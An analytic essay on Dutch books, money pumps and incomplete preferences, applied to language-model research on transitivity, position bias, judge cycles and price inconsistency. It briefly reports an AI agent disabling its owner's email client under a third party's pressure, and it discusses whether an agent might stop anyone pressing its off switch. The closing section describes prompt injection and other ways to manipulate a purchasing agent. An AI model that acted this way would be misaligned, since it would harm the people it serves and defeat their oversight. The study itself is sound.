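Dutch books, like the coin-toss ticket that cost an apple and paid back 0.8, are the counterpart of money pumps for beliefs. The standard setup treats a person's degree of belief in something as the price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it is true. Suppose she puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 40%, the chance of snow at 20%, and the chance of one or the other at 50%, and is sure that there won't be both. A bookmaker sells her a rain ticket for 40p and a snow ticket for 20p, and buys a "rain or snow" ticket from her for 50p. If it rains or snows, she collects £1 and pays out £1, and if it does neither, no ticket pays out. Either way, she has spent 60p on tickets and received 50p, so she loses 10p.

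Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument in the 1920s and 1930s. If someone's betting prices break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. A converse theorem shows that no such set exists if her prices obey those laws.

The converse holds whether or not the beliefs are true. A tourist who is certain that it will rain in the Sahara tomorrow can have coherent beliefs. A local who knows better could win a lot of money from him, but no set of bets he would accept guarantees him a loss whatever the weather. The buyer of the overpriced machine part is in the same position, so a test for Dutch books would not reveal his mistake.

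A bookmaker can offer all his bets at once, so he doesn't need repeated access or a forgetful customer. But the customer can then see that the whole set loses money. The philosopher Frederic Schick argued that someone who would accept each deal separately need not accept them all together, because the value of a package can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. If Schick is right, the bets still show that the customer's opinions are inconsistent, but she can avoid the loss by refusing the set. His objection also applies to money pumps.

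*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) uses Dutch books to train language models. A simulated trader looks for inconsistent probabilities in the model's answers, and training penalizes the model for what the trader could win. On statements and their negations, the trained model did 193 times better than a control. A follow-up test showed that much of this improvement came from another part of the training, which directly rewards accurate probabilities.

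The follow-up also exposed a limit of the measure. Larger models had seemed more coherent at least partly because they gave degenerate answers more confidently. For instance, a model could avoid contradicting itself on such pairs by giving every statement a probability of 1 and every negation a probability of 0, but its answers would be useless.

### Estimating what a trader could take

Preferences between goods usually show up as purchases at various prices. In 2011 the economists Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum introduced the money pump index, which measures how much an arbitrageur could earn from a shopper's inconsistent purchases, as a share of the shopper's spending. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) gives a small example with three goods and two baskets. The currency is added here for convenience.

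| | Basket she bought | What she paid | Price of the other basket that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Basket 1 | £11 | £8 |
| Day 2 | Basket 2 | £9 | £7 |

On day 1 she chose basket 1 even though basket 2 was cheaper, and on day 2 she chose basket 2 even though basket 1 was cheaper. If prices kept alternating like this, an arbitrageur could buy each basket on the day it was cheap and sell it to her on the day it was expensive. He would spend £8 + £7 = £15 and collect £11 + £9 = £20. The index for this cycle is 5/20 = 0.25.

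In general, for a cycle of *m* purchases in which she bought basket *xⁱ* at prices *pⁱ*,

MPI = Σᵢ *pⁱ* · (*xⁱ* − *xⁱ⁺¹*) / Σᵢ *pⁱ* · *xⁱ*,

where the basket after the last is the first one again. The index counts a cycle only if she could have afforded the next basket at every step, and if at least one of those baskets was strictly cheaper than the one she bought. Kader's full example has a third purchase, which creates two more cycles with values of 0.125 and 0.200. The average over the three is about 0.19.

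Averages like this become hard to compute as the number of purchases grows. With 25 purchases, there are more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone. Kader instead estimated the average by sampling, and applied the method to the supermarket records of 396 households whose purchases were inconsistent. The results were close to earlier estimates that used only short cycles.

The index measures an opportunity to pump these households, which nobody set out to do. Some of the apparent cycles may come from changes in taste, for example if someone had guests one week. An arbitrageur can also profit from someone whose preferences are consistent. Suppose a man buys ten bags of coffee at £3 just after payday, and five bags at £2 when he has only £10 left, spending £40 in total. A trader who bought five bags at £3 and ten at £2 would spend £35, so he could supply the same coffee for £40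 and keep £5. But the man's choices fit a preference for more coffee, since he couldn't afford ten bags on the day they were cheaper.

*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a condition called cyclical monotonicity, which also rules out profits of this kind. The condition is stricter than having consistent preferences. It holds when the purchases fit a utility function in which an extra pound is always worth the same to the buyer.

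### Twelve models choosing between portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between financial portfolios. They described each option by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), asked the model which it preferred, and made it answer with a single letter. The models could not reason before answering, and several were about two years old. For the seven open-weight models, Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores that determine the probability of each letter. For the five proprietary models, they mostly asked the same question many times and counted the answers.

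The transitivity test used sets of three portfolios, with each pair compared in a separate prompt. A model that preferred the first portfolio to the second and the second to the third passed if it also preferred the first to the third. A model choosing at random would pass about half the time, so the expected score from chance is 0.5.

| Model | Transitivity | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Trade-offs decided by position |
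|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.322 | 16% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.644 | 20% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.122 | 4% |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.824 | 9% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.327 | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.920 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.763 | 15% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | not reported |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | not reported |
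| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | not reported |

Most models scored above 0.95. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the exception, with a cycle in about one case in seven. (The paper's text gives 0.957 as the lowest score, which leaves out this model.) The scores also depend somewhat on wording. Ministral's score fell from 0.994 to 0.893 when the prompt presented the portfolios as a compact table, and Gemma 2's fell from 0.986 to 0.890 with more neutral wording.

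The models did much worse on independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition on menus that is distinct from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. The score is 1 if the odds stay the same. A score of 0.920 corresponds to a shift in the odds of about 17%, and a score of 0.122 to a shift by a factor of about 15.

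A shift like that need not change the model's choice. If a model favours one portfolio by 1,500 to 1 and the odds drop to 100 to 1, it will still almost always choose that portfolio. But if the odds start at 2 to 1, the same fifteenfold shift can reverse the choice. A seller who controls the menu could therefore add a useless third option to push the model towards the product he wants to sell, but only if the model was already close to indifferent and he knew which way the useless option would push it.

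### What a trader gains by choosing the order

Many language models favour an option because of its position in the list. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect before scoring transitivity by asking every question twice, with the options swapped, and taking half the difference between the results. Suppose a portfolio leads by 2 on the model's internal scale on merit, and whichever option is listed first gains 1. Each result is the first option's score minus the second's. When the portfolio is first, the result is 3. When it is second, its lead falls to 1, so the result is −1. Half the difference between 3 and −1 is 2, the portfolio's lead on merit.

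This is a sensible way to find out what a model prefers, but a trader who writes the offers doesn't have to make the correction. The last column of the table gives the share of trade-offs between risk and return in which the model chose the same position in both orders, and so switched portfolios. Across the seven open-weight models, this happened in 14% of the trade-offs, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own standards. It happened in none of the 1,260 choices where one portfolio was better on both risk and return.

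The bias probably causes only small losses, because it determines a model's choice only when the model values the options almost equally, so choosing the wrong one loses little value. Buchanan and Foster treat the bias as harmless for a different reason. Their main text says it affects choices only when the two portfolios are identical, but their own figures for trade-offs don't support that claim.

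We can roughly estimate how much return this bias is worth by dividing Buchanan and Foster's estimate of the position bonus by their estimate of how strongly each model responds to returns. For Gemma 4, the favoured position is worth about 0.4 percentage points of expected return, so the model picks the portfolio with the higher return if the difference is bigger than that. For Llama 3.1 (8B), the position is worth about 4.5 percentage points, which is a lot when the portfolios on offer return between 2% and 18%. These are averages, and Buchanan and Foster found that the bias varies between menus.

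A small loss can also be repeated. Suppose Gemma 4 holds portfolio X and considers Y equally good. A trader offers Y in the favoured position, with its return cut by 0.3 points, and the model accepts. The trader then offers X in the favoured position, with its return 0.6 points below the original, and the model accepts again. It now holds X at a lower return, and ten rounds would reduce the return by 6 points. The model's preferences, as Buchanan and Foster measure them, contain no cycle. The trader creates one by changing the order of the options, and presenting each offer in both orders would prevent this.

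Letting the models reason doesn't clearly help. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their thinking before answering, the position bias grew in all four, though it changed direction in one. Training may help more. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a given utility function, with extra penalties for position effects and cycles, and it then treated identical portfolios almost equally. But in one of the two versions, 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios still produced a cycle, slightly worse than before training.

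### When no single ranking fits

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) reached a less favourable result in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair among 50 items, using four wordings and both orders, several times each. In two tasks, the models judged which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit. In the other two, they judged which of two American cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

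Researchers usually explain cycles in such data as noise. They assume that a model has a single ranking and sometimes makes a mistake, especially when two items are close. Chawla and colleagues tested a consequence of this assumption called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then it should pick A over C at least as often as the larger of these two rates:

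*p*(A over C) ≥ max{*p*(A over B), *p*(B over C)}.

If a model has one ranking, A and C are further apart on it than either is from B, so the model should confuse them less. The researchers measured how far the models fell short of this and compared it with the shortfall that random error would produce in a model with one ranking. The actual shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. It remained significant when they looked at one wording and one order at a time, so changes in wording or order don't explain it.

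In one example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and a male executive rather than an old woman. But between the old woman and the athlete, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

This result is compatible with Buchanan and Foster's, because the two tests measure different things. Suppose a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. It fails the test of Chawla and colleagues, because 70% is less than 80%, but passes Buchanan and Foster's, because it picks A over C more often than not. The tasks also differ. A portfolio described by two numbers is easy to score on a single scale, while jokes and people in the path of a car have no obvious scale.

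Cycles in the two factual tasks are better described as inconsistent beliefs than as cyclic preferences. For example, a model might rank Denver above Boston, Boston above Seattle and Seattle above Denver by population. The corresponding threat is a Dutch book rather than a money pump.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent rankings and draws on one or another when it answers. A well-known example from social choice theory shows how this produces cycles. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B a third of the time each. It then picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times out of three.

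The mixture model often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. For the moral dilemmas, it used the equivalent of 4.9 rankings for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for the human participants. But it used only one for Gemma 3 12B in three of the four tasks. The choices in nearly all cases had failed the test for a single ranking, so a mixture of rankings probably isn't the whole explanation.

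### Stable cycles, shifting rankings and chance

A trader can expect an agent with a stable cycle to accept every swap. If the agent instead draws a new ranking for each offer, as in the example with three rankings, it will accept each swap two times out of three. A trader who repeats refused offers will still complete the cycle, in an average of four and a half offers instead of three, as long as the fee is too small to affect the agent's answer. If the agent draws one ranking and keeps it for a whole conversation, the trader can't pump it in that conversation. The trader would have to spread the swaps over several conversations, which works only if the agent's goods carry over from one to the next.

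An agent that answers at random can lose money without having cyclic preferences. If it accepts half of all offers, a trader can exploit it with only two items by charging $1 to swap A for B and $1 to swap back, repeating each offer until the agent agrees. This doesn't fit the definition of a money pump, because the agent's preferences don't make the trades acceptable. The agent could protect itself by sticking to its earlier answer. That wouldn't help an agent with stable cyclic preferences, which already gives the same answers every time.

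So a single inconsistent set of answers is weak evidence of cyclic preferences, and researchers have to repeat the questions. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) did this with ten random seeds for each of several Llama models, using Tversky's gambles and two later sets. The study then used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses account for the data. This suits the question better than counting cycles, because an agent with a transitive ranking will still produce some cycles if it makes occasional mistakes.

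### Judges that go in circles

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested three such judges for cyclic preferences among long answers to questions, where a judge prefers one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. GPT-4o did this 4.7% of the time, Llama-4-Scout 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-flash 15.3%. Each judgment was the majority of three runs at a setting meant to minimize randomness, so chance variation between runs probably explains only part of these cycles.

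A judge that owns nothing has no money to take, but the people who rely on it can still lose. Suppose a developer has a judge compare two answers and then compare the winner with a third. If the judge's preferences form a cycle, the answer that enters last always wins, so someone who controls the order of the comparisons can make any of the three win.

### The same hour at different prices

Researchers can also look for inconsistent preferences in the prices a model accepts. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, told six models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether to accept money in return for an inconvenience, such as waiting another hour for an appointment. They varied the payment to find the amount each model accepted half the time. They then changed the prompt in ways that shouldn't matter much, including translating it.

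| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €6.14 | €1.72 | over €1,000 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €16.34 | €29.99 | €5.94 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €7.40 | €10.88 | €4.76 |

These models are old, and differences in the cost of living don't seem to explain the pattern. Llama is the most striking case, because its price barely changed when Cedro and colleagues varied the user's gender or the kind of appointment.

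A trader who could choose the language might exploit this in two steps. He first offers Llama €2 in English to make the user wait an hour, and the model accepts. Then he offers in Chinese to cancel the wait if the user returns the €2 and pays another €5. If an hour is really worth over €1,000 to the model in Chinese, it should agree, which would leave the user with no wait and €5 less than at the start. The second step is a guess, because Cedro and colleagues asked only what a model would accept for a wait, not what it would pay to avoid one, and people, at least, often give very different answers to these two questions.

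Most of the models also turned down free money in some cases, including €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. They appear to have chosen a dominated option, which Buchanan and Foster's models never did. When the researchers asked the models why they refused, they often said that such an offer was suspicious. If a model does suspect a catch, refusing isn't a mistake given what it believes, but the user still doesn't get the money. The models refused such offers much less often when asked to reason first.

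### From inconsistent answers to lost money

Buchanan and Foster warn that if a model's choices cycle, a counterparty can repeatedly take money from the principal. Their experiment tests only whether the choices cycle. The models chose between portfolios in separate prompts, without holding or paying for anything. The same is true of the other tests of choices and judgments described here.

No one seems to have published an experiment that runs a money pump on a language-model agent, with goods to hold and a fee for each swap, though such a test may exist outside the research literature. The closest work is *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024), which examines whether a model would want to remove cycles from its preferences. The method is to give the model a goal and a set of resources, such as cards in a game, and ask which resource it prefers in every possible pair. Each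 cycle found in the answers is then shown to the model, which is asked whether it wants to change its preferences to remove it. This could show whether a model tends to repair its own inconsistencies, but not whether it would lose anything by keeping them.

An experiment on real losses would have to let the agent see its balance and earlier trades, as it would in a real job. The agent might then notice that the trades form a cycle and stop, as a person probably would. The experiment would also need a comparison group of agents that are offered the same number of trades for a fee, but in a sequence that doesn't lead back to the start. Otherwise, a model that accepts most offers because its training made it agreeable would look as if it had cyclic preferences.

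## Incomplete preferences and losses the agent was free to avoid

Nora has booked a week in the mountains with breakfast included, and a friend offers her a week in Vienna in exchange. She compares the walking in the mountains with the concerts in Vienna and ranks neither holiday above the other. She prefers the mountains with breakfast to the mountains without it, but even without breakfast she ranks the mountains neither above nor below Vienna.

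Nora has what philosophers call a preferential gap between Vienna and the mountains without breakfast, so her preferences are incomplete. If she were indifferent between the two, adding breakfast would make her prefer the mountains, and it doesn't. The small-improvement test uses this reasoning to distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. If an agent prefers A+ to A, but ranks B neither above nor below either of them, the agent isn't indifferent between A and B.

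Such gaps are everywhere in ordinary life, as Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) note in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Nora has a gap because she compared the two holidays and still ranked neither at least as high as the other. Not having compared them yet wouldn't by itself be a gap. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* likens preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work each one out when asked.

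The test assumes that a small improvement always breaks exact indifference. Suppose a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. She is indifferent between two lumps and each of the other amounts, so she has no gap, but she gives the same answers as Nora because her indifference is not transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derived the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness.

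We can picture Nora's gap as two ways of scoring the holidays, depending on how much weight she gives to walking and to concerts.

| Holiday | Score if walking counts for more | Score if concerts count for more |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains with breakfast | 11 | 7 |
| Mountains without breakfast | 10 | 6 |
| Vienna | 6 | 10 |

She prefers one holiday to another only if it scores higher in both columns. Neither column alone represents her preferences, because each ranks Vienna against the mountains, which she does not rank.

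### A pump that the agent can refuse

Nora swaps the mountains with breakfast for Vienna. Her friend then offers to swap Vienna for the mountains without breakfast, and she accepts. She has lost her breakfast, although neither swap gave her something she ranked below what she was holding. If she had been exactly indifferent between Vienna and the mountains with breakfast, she would have refused the second swap, because she would have preferred Vienna to the mountains without breakfast.

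Nora's preferences permit both swaps but require neither, whereas the diner with cyclic preferences over pizza prefers every swap he makes. If Nora tosses a coin at each offer, she has a 1/2 chance of keeping the mountains with breakfast, a 1/4 chance of ending up in Vienna and a 1/4 chance of losing her breakfast. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and considers it an implausible scheme for taking someone's money, since the trader may just end up swapping one holiday for the other.

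Refusing to trade whenever she has no preference protects Nora from the money pump, but it can also make her miss a gain. Suppose she starts with the mountains without breakfast and can swap them for Vienna, and then swap Vienna for the mountains with breakfast. She will refuse Vienna because she doesn't prefer it to what she has, so she will never get the breakfast.

### Thornley's criticism and his rule

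Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent must maximize expected utility or risk pursuing dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage aren't about losses. Dutch book results are, but they constrain only beliefs, not preferences.

The complete class theorem comes closer. It shows that a policy for choosing actions based on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility under some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a nonzero probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to Nora. Thornley finds the same gap in Omohundro's derivation and says that Omohundro overlooked completeness.

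Money-pump arguments connect the axioms to losses, but they rely on assumptions, which may be false, about how an agent chooses. Completeness is especially important because Gustafsson uses it as a premise in his arguments for full transitivity, continuity and the usual version of independence. His pump against cyclic preferences doesn't need completeness, so giving it up would not protect the diner.

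Thornley proposes a rule that agents like Nora should not choose any option they rank below one they previously turned down. Nora gave up the mountains with breakfast, so she must now refuse the mountains without it. She goes to Vienna and, judged by her own preferences, has lost nothing.

The diner could also avoid the loss by remembering what he has given up, but he would then have to refuse a slice he prefers to the one in his hand. Thornley argues that an agent whose only fault is having incomplete preferences never has to refuse an option it prefers to the one it holds. Thornley assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices.

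Suppose Nora has turned down the mountains with breakfast and must now choose between holidays X and Y. If X is worse than the holiday she turned down, she has to choose Y. That would go against her preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then both X and Y would be worse than the holiday she turned down, and she wouldn't have turned it down if she had seen this coming.

Thornley later broadened the rule to cover missed gains as well. Under this version, an agent should rule out any series of trades if another available series leads to something it prefers, and choose freely among the rest. If Nora starts without breakfast and foresees both offers, she will swap for Vienna. She can then keep Vienna or trade it for the mountains with breakfast.

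### Petersen's formal result

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a rule of this kind works in a much wider range of cases. An agent is unexploitable in Petersen's sense, which differs from the game-theoretic one, if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to. Petersen calls an agent with both properties invulnerable.

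The result builds on a rule from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). An agent following this rule strikes out every option that it ranks below another, and then every option that it considers exactly as good as one it has struck out. Petersen adds a tie-breaker for choices made in sequence, and calls the combined rule Dynamic Strong Maximality. When the agent's current preferences allow several plans, the tie-breaker excludes any that was dominated when the agent considered its plans earlier. Nora's current preferences allow her to swap Vienna for the mountains without breakfast. But at the outset, swapping twice was worse than not swapping at all, so the tie-breaker excludes this second swap.

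The preferences need not be transitive. Petersen assumes only that they contain no cycle in which the agent finds each option at least as good as the next and strictly prefers at least one of them. Under that assumption:

- When the agent knows what each choice leads to, its preferences cannot force it into a loss, even if it never looks ahead.
- If it does look ahead and uses the tie-breaker, it also never stumbles into a loss or misses a sure gain.
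- This remains true when chance plays a part, whether the agent replans at every step or reasons backwards from the end. The replanning agent needs one further condition, that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

The proofs assume that the agent has precise probabilities and that the decision problem has finitely many plans. The tie-breaker is essential in some cases, since Petersen also shows that an agent reasoning backwards with Bradley's rule alone can end up worse off than it needed to be.

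### The cost of remembering

An agent that follows Thornley's rule has to remember the options it has turned down, including those it never held. If Nora forgets about the breakfast between the first swap and the second, the pump works again. It also works on an AI agent that keeps no record between conversations, if the two swaps happen in separate conversations.

The agent's choices also depend on its history. Suppose Nora's sister has the same preferences but won her week in Vienna in a raffle. She may swap it for the mountains without breakfast, while Nora may not, even though they hold the same holiday and face the same offer. To predict what Nora will do, one has to know what she gave up.

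Gustafsson objects to this dependence on history. When Nora decides whether to give up Vienna, the mountains with breakfast are no longer available, so he regards them as a sunk cost. He assumes that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still get, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. On this principle, Nora could rationally give up Vienna for the mountains without breakfast.

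If so, her mistake must have come earlier. When she gave up the mountains with breakfast, she could not gain anything she preferred to them, and she risked getting something worse. Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent would have been cautious and refused. Caution protects Nora from the simple pump, but he has another pump that works because she is cautious. In her holiday example, it consists of four offers. She knows about all of them in advance, and accepting any one ends the dealing.

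1. Swap the mountains with breakfast for the mountains without breakfast.
2. Swap them for the mountains without breakfast and pay a £5 fee.
3. Swap them for Vienna.
4. Swap them for Vienna and pay a £5 fee.

Suppose £5 is also too little to settle the comparison between Vienna and the mountains. At the fourth offer, Nora might accept or refuse. So if she refuses the third, she risks going to Vienna with a fee, which is worse than Vienna without one, and she can't get anything she prefers to Vienna without the fee. Being cautious, she accepts the third offer. This means that at the second offer she is choosing between Vienna without a fee and the mountains with a £5 fee and no breakfast, and she might choose either. So if she refuses the first offer, she risks losing both £5 and her breakfast, and she can't get anything she prefers to the mountains without breakfast. She therefore accepts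 the first offer and loses her breakfast, which she would have kept by refusing all four.

This pump forces a cautious Nora to lose, but it doesn't work if she follows Thornley's rule or Petersen's. She can plan to refuse every offer and stick to the plan without turning down something she prefers. When the fourth offer comes, she rules out Vienna with a fee because she has already turned down Vienna without the fee. She can therefore refuse the earlier offers without worrying about how she will choose later.

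The disagreement is about whether a past option may break a tie between present ones. Gustafsson usually objects that sticking to a plan makes people act against their preferences, but Nora never has to act against hers. He could still ask why she should care about an option that is gone, which is a reasonable question about what rationality requires. But as with resolute choice, a designer could build an agent that takes such options into account anyway.

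### Contracts that complete the preferences

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences make an agent lose value in a different way. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they treat an agent with such preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In their example, John and David are choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy last and David ranks it first. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom even when those two swaps would have got them pepperoni.

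John and David can do better by signing a contract in which each agrees to stop vetoing a swap the other wants. If one of these swaps would come up more often than the other, they can make the contract partly random, so that on average they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is then that they sometimes get pepperoni, which they both prefer, instead of mushroom.

The same reasoning applies to Nora if we treat the two columns of her table as committee members. Suppose she plans a hundred holidays, starting with the mountains without breakfast for fifty of them and with Vienna for the other fifty. Each time, she can swap the mountains without breakfast for Vienna, and then Vienna for the mountains with breakfast. If she trades only for what she prefers, she refuses every swap. If she instead commits to accepting the first swap every time and the second swap half the time,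 she still goes to Vienna fifty times on average, but gets breakfast on all her trips to the mountains.

Wentworth and Lorell would make the random choice once, when the agent signs the contract. Afterwards the agent has one fixed set of preferences, which a utility function can represent. They conclude that preferences with gaps like Nora's are unstable, because an agent that has them gains by completing them. They present this as an intuitive argument and list several problems with it. For example, the committee members have to agree on how likely the offers are. The members also ignore the future when they trade, though they considered it when they signed the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer or a training process could look ahead on the agent's behalf.

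Thornley answers that the contract improves only on a shortsighted policy of refusing offers whenever the agent has no preference. If Nora follows his broader rule and foresees both offers, she already avoids ending up in the mountains without breakfast, so the contract doesn't help her. If she doesn't foresee them, she will miss the breakfast but won't know it, so she has no reason to change her preferences. A designer might know, but might also want to keep the gaps in her preferences.

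Wentworth replies that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers will come. Suppose Nora has the mountains without breakfast and can swap them for Vienna, but there is only a 50% chance that someone will then offer her the mountains with breakfast. If she swaps and accepts that offer when it comes, her expected score is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 6 = 8.5 in the walking column and 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 10 = 8.5 in the concerts column. If she doesn't swap, her scores are 10 and 6. Neither plan is better in both columns, so on Thornley's view she may keep what she has without making a mistake.

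This works for a single holiday but not for a long series. Suppose Nora faces the same choice a hundred times. She stays put fifty times, and the other fifty times she swaps for Vienna and turns down any offer of breakfast. Each choice is permissible by itself, and together they give her fifty weeks in Vienna and fifty in the mountains without breakfast. But this plan is dominated, because if she had always swapped and accepted any offer of breakfast, she would have had, on average, fifty weeks in Vienna and fifty in the mountains with breakfast.

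Nora can avoid this by treating the whole series as one decision, as Petersen's rule allows. But then she can't stay put on some occasions and turn down breakfast on others. An agent with a fixed exchange rate between walking and concerts would never combine those choices either. So Wentworth and Lorell are right that avoiding waste over a long series makes her behave more like an agent with complete preferences.

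Chance causes another difficulty, because incomplete preferences over outcomes don't determine how to compare gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains a week in Vienna and which a week in the mountains, and Nora's friend then adds a breakfast voucher to the left one. The left envelope now gives her the same chances of each holiday, plus breakfast. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that she must prefer it. Bales and colleagues defend a more permissive principle, which lets her take either envelope because, however the coin landed, she doesn't rank what is in the right one below what is in the left. She may then pass up a free breakfast because of the gap in her preferences, though she could avoid this by comparing the envelopes by their expected scores in both columns.

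### Has the agent completed its preferences after all?

Once Nora has given up the mountains with breakfast for Vienna, she will refuse the mountains without breakfast whenever someone offers them, just as someone who prefers Vienna would. In an exchange below Petersen's article, Wentworth objected that the rule merely moves the completion of preferences to the start. The agent somehow picks a plan, and from then on it behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

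Petersen replies that we should distinguish what an agent happens to choose from what its preferences require. A mule that can't rank hay against water may walk towards the water, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it doesn't follow that the mule prefers water. Similarly, if Nora faced a fresh choice next year between Vienna and the mountains without breakfast, she might choose the mountains.

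Some utility function will fit any single series of choices Nora makes under the rule, so nobody could detect her gap by watching one series. But no fixed utility function would fit her behaviour over many fresh choices, because she would sometimes pick Vienna over the mountains with breakfast, sometimes pick the mountains without breakfast over Vienna, and always pick breakfast when the holidays were otherwise the same.

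Petersen also asks whether the gaps could gradually close as the agent meets offers it had not considered. If these offers only rearrange options it already knew about, it can still choose among the plans it first found acceptable. But if they bring new options, some gaps can close in practice. For example, Nora may have given up the mountains with breakfast for Vienna without imagining that anyone would offer her the mountains without breakfast. She must now refuse that offer, although she originally had no preference between Vienna and the mountains without breakfast.

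Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the options fall into groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, then at least one option from each group stays open, however many choices the agent faces. Nora has two groups, the mountain holidays and Vienna, so her choice between the mountains with breakfast and Vienna remains open. The guarantee is modest, because it would still cover only two options if there were a hundred versions of each holiday. The proof also doesn't cover cases that combine surprises with chance events. For problems whose structure the agent knows, Petersen relies on a conceptual argument, not a proof.

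Wentworth's concern is what the agent does after it has chosen a plan. Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that let people switch them off. Such an agent would have a preferential gap between being switched off earlier and later, so it would not spend resources to influence the timing. Wentworth worries that the agent might arbitrarily pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, and then stop anyone from pressing it. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans at the start is not enough to prevent this. Thornley's proposal adds further conditions on how the agent chooses, but Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent would behave if it followed both those conditions and Dynamic Strong Maximality.

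Thornley acknowledges a further weakness. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to resist changes to its goals, but this reason doesn't clearly apply to gaps in preferences. If a hypnotist offered to make Nora prefer Vienna to the mountains, she could accept without going against any of her present preferences, because she doesn't rank Vienna below the mountains now. She would then go to Vienna more often.

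## Manipulation: losing through false beliefs, pressure and planted instructions

The buyer of the machine part lost £15 because the salesman's lie led him to pay £55 instead of £40. In general, the loss from manipulation is the gap between what an agent would have obtained by acting on accurate information and what it obtained under the manipulator's influence:

loss = U(*a*\*) − U(*a*ₘ),

where *a*\* is what the agent would have chosen with accurate information, *a*ₘ is what it chose under the influence, and U is the utility function it had before the manipulator went to work. To measure a principal's loss, we use the principal's utility function instead.

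Nobody has complete information, so most decisions fall short of this benchmark even when nobody interferes. We therefore also need to ask what the agent would have done without the manipulator. If the buyer would have paid £50 anyway to avoid crossing the road, the lie accounts for only £5 of the £15.

### Five routes to the same £15

Suppose a firm sends an AI agent to buy the part, and the agent, like the firm, wants the lowest price. The salesman can give the agent a false belief about prices by telling it that the going price is £60. The firm loses £15, and the agent also loses by its own preferences.

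He can get the same result without saying anything false. He shows the agent three genuine receipts for £60 and doesn't mention the shop across the road. If the agent assumes the receipts are a fair sample, it will form a false belief about the market, and again both the firm and the agent lose.

He can also use social pressure, by repeating that £55 is fair or by sounding hurt when the agent hesitates. This may not change the agent's beliefs about prices, but it makes refusing more unpleasant. If training has left the agent with a preference for pleasing whoever it talks to, giving in may leave it better off by its own preferences, while the firm still pays £15 too much. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 experiment in which an agent disabled its owner's email client after somebody else kept urging it to delete a message.

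An AI agent may also mistake a sentence in a document it reads, such as the salesman's price list, for an order from the firm. Such a sentence is called a prompt injection. The agent may know that the part costs £40 elsewhere, but it has a false belief about what the firm has asked for. The firm loses £15, and an agent that wants to carry out the firm's wishes fails to do so.

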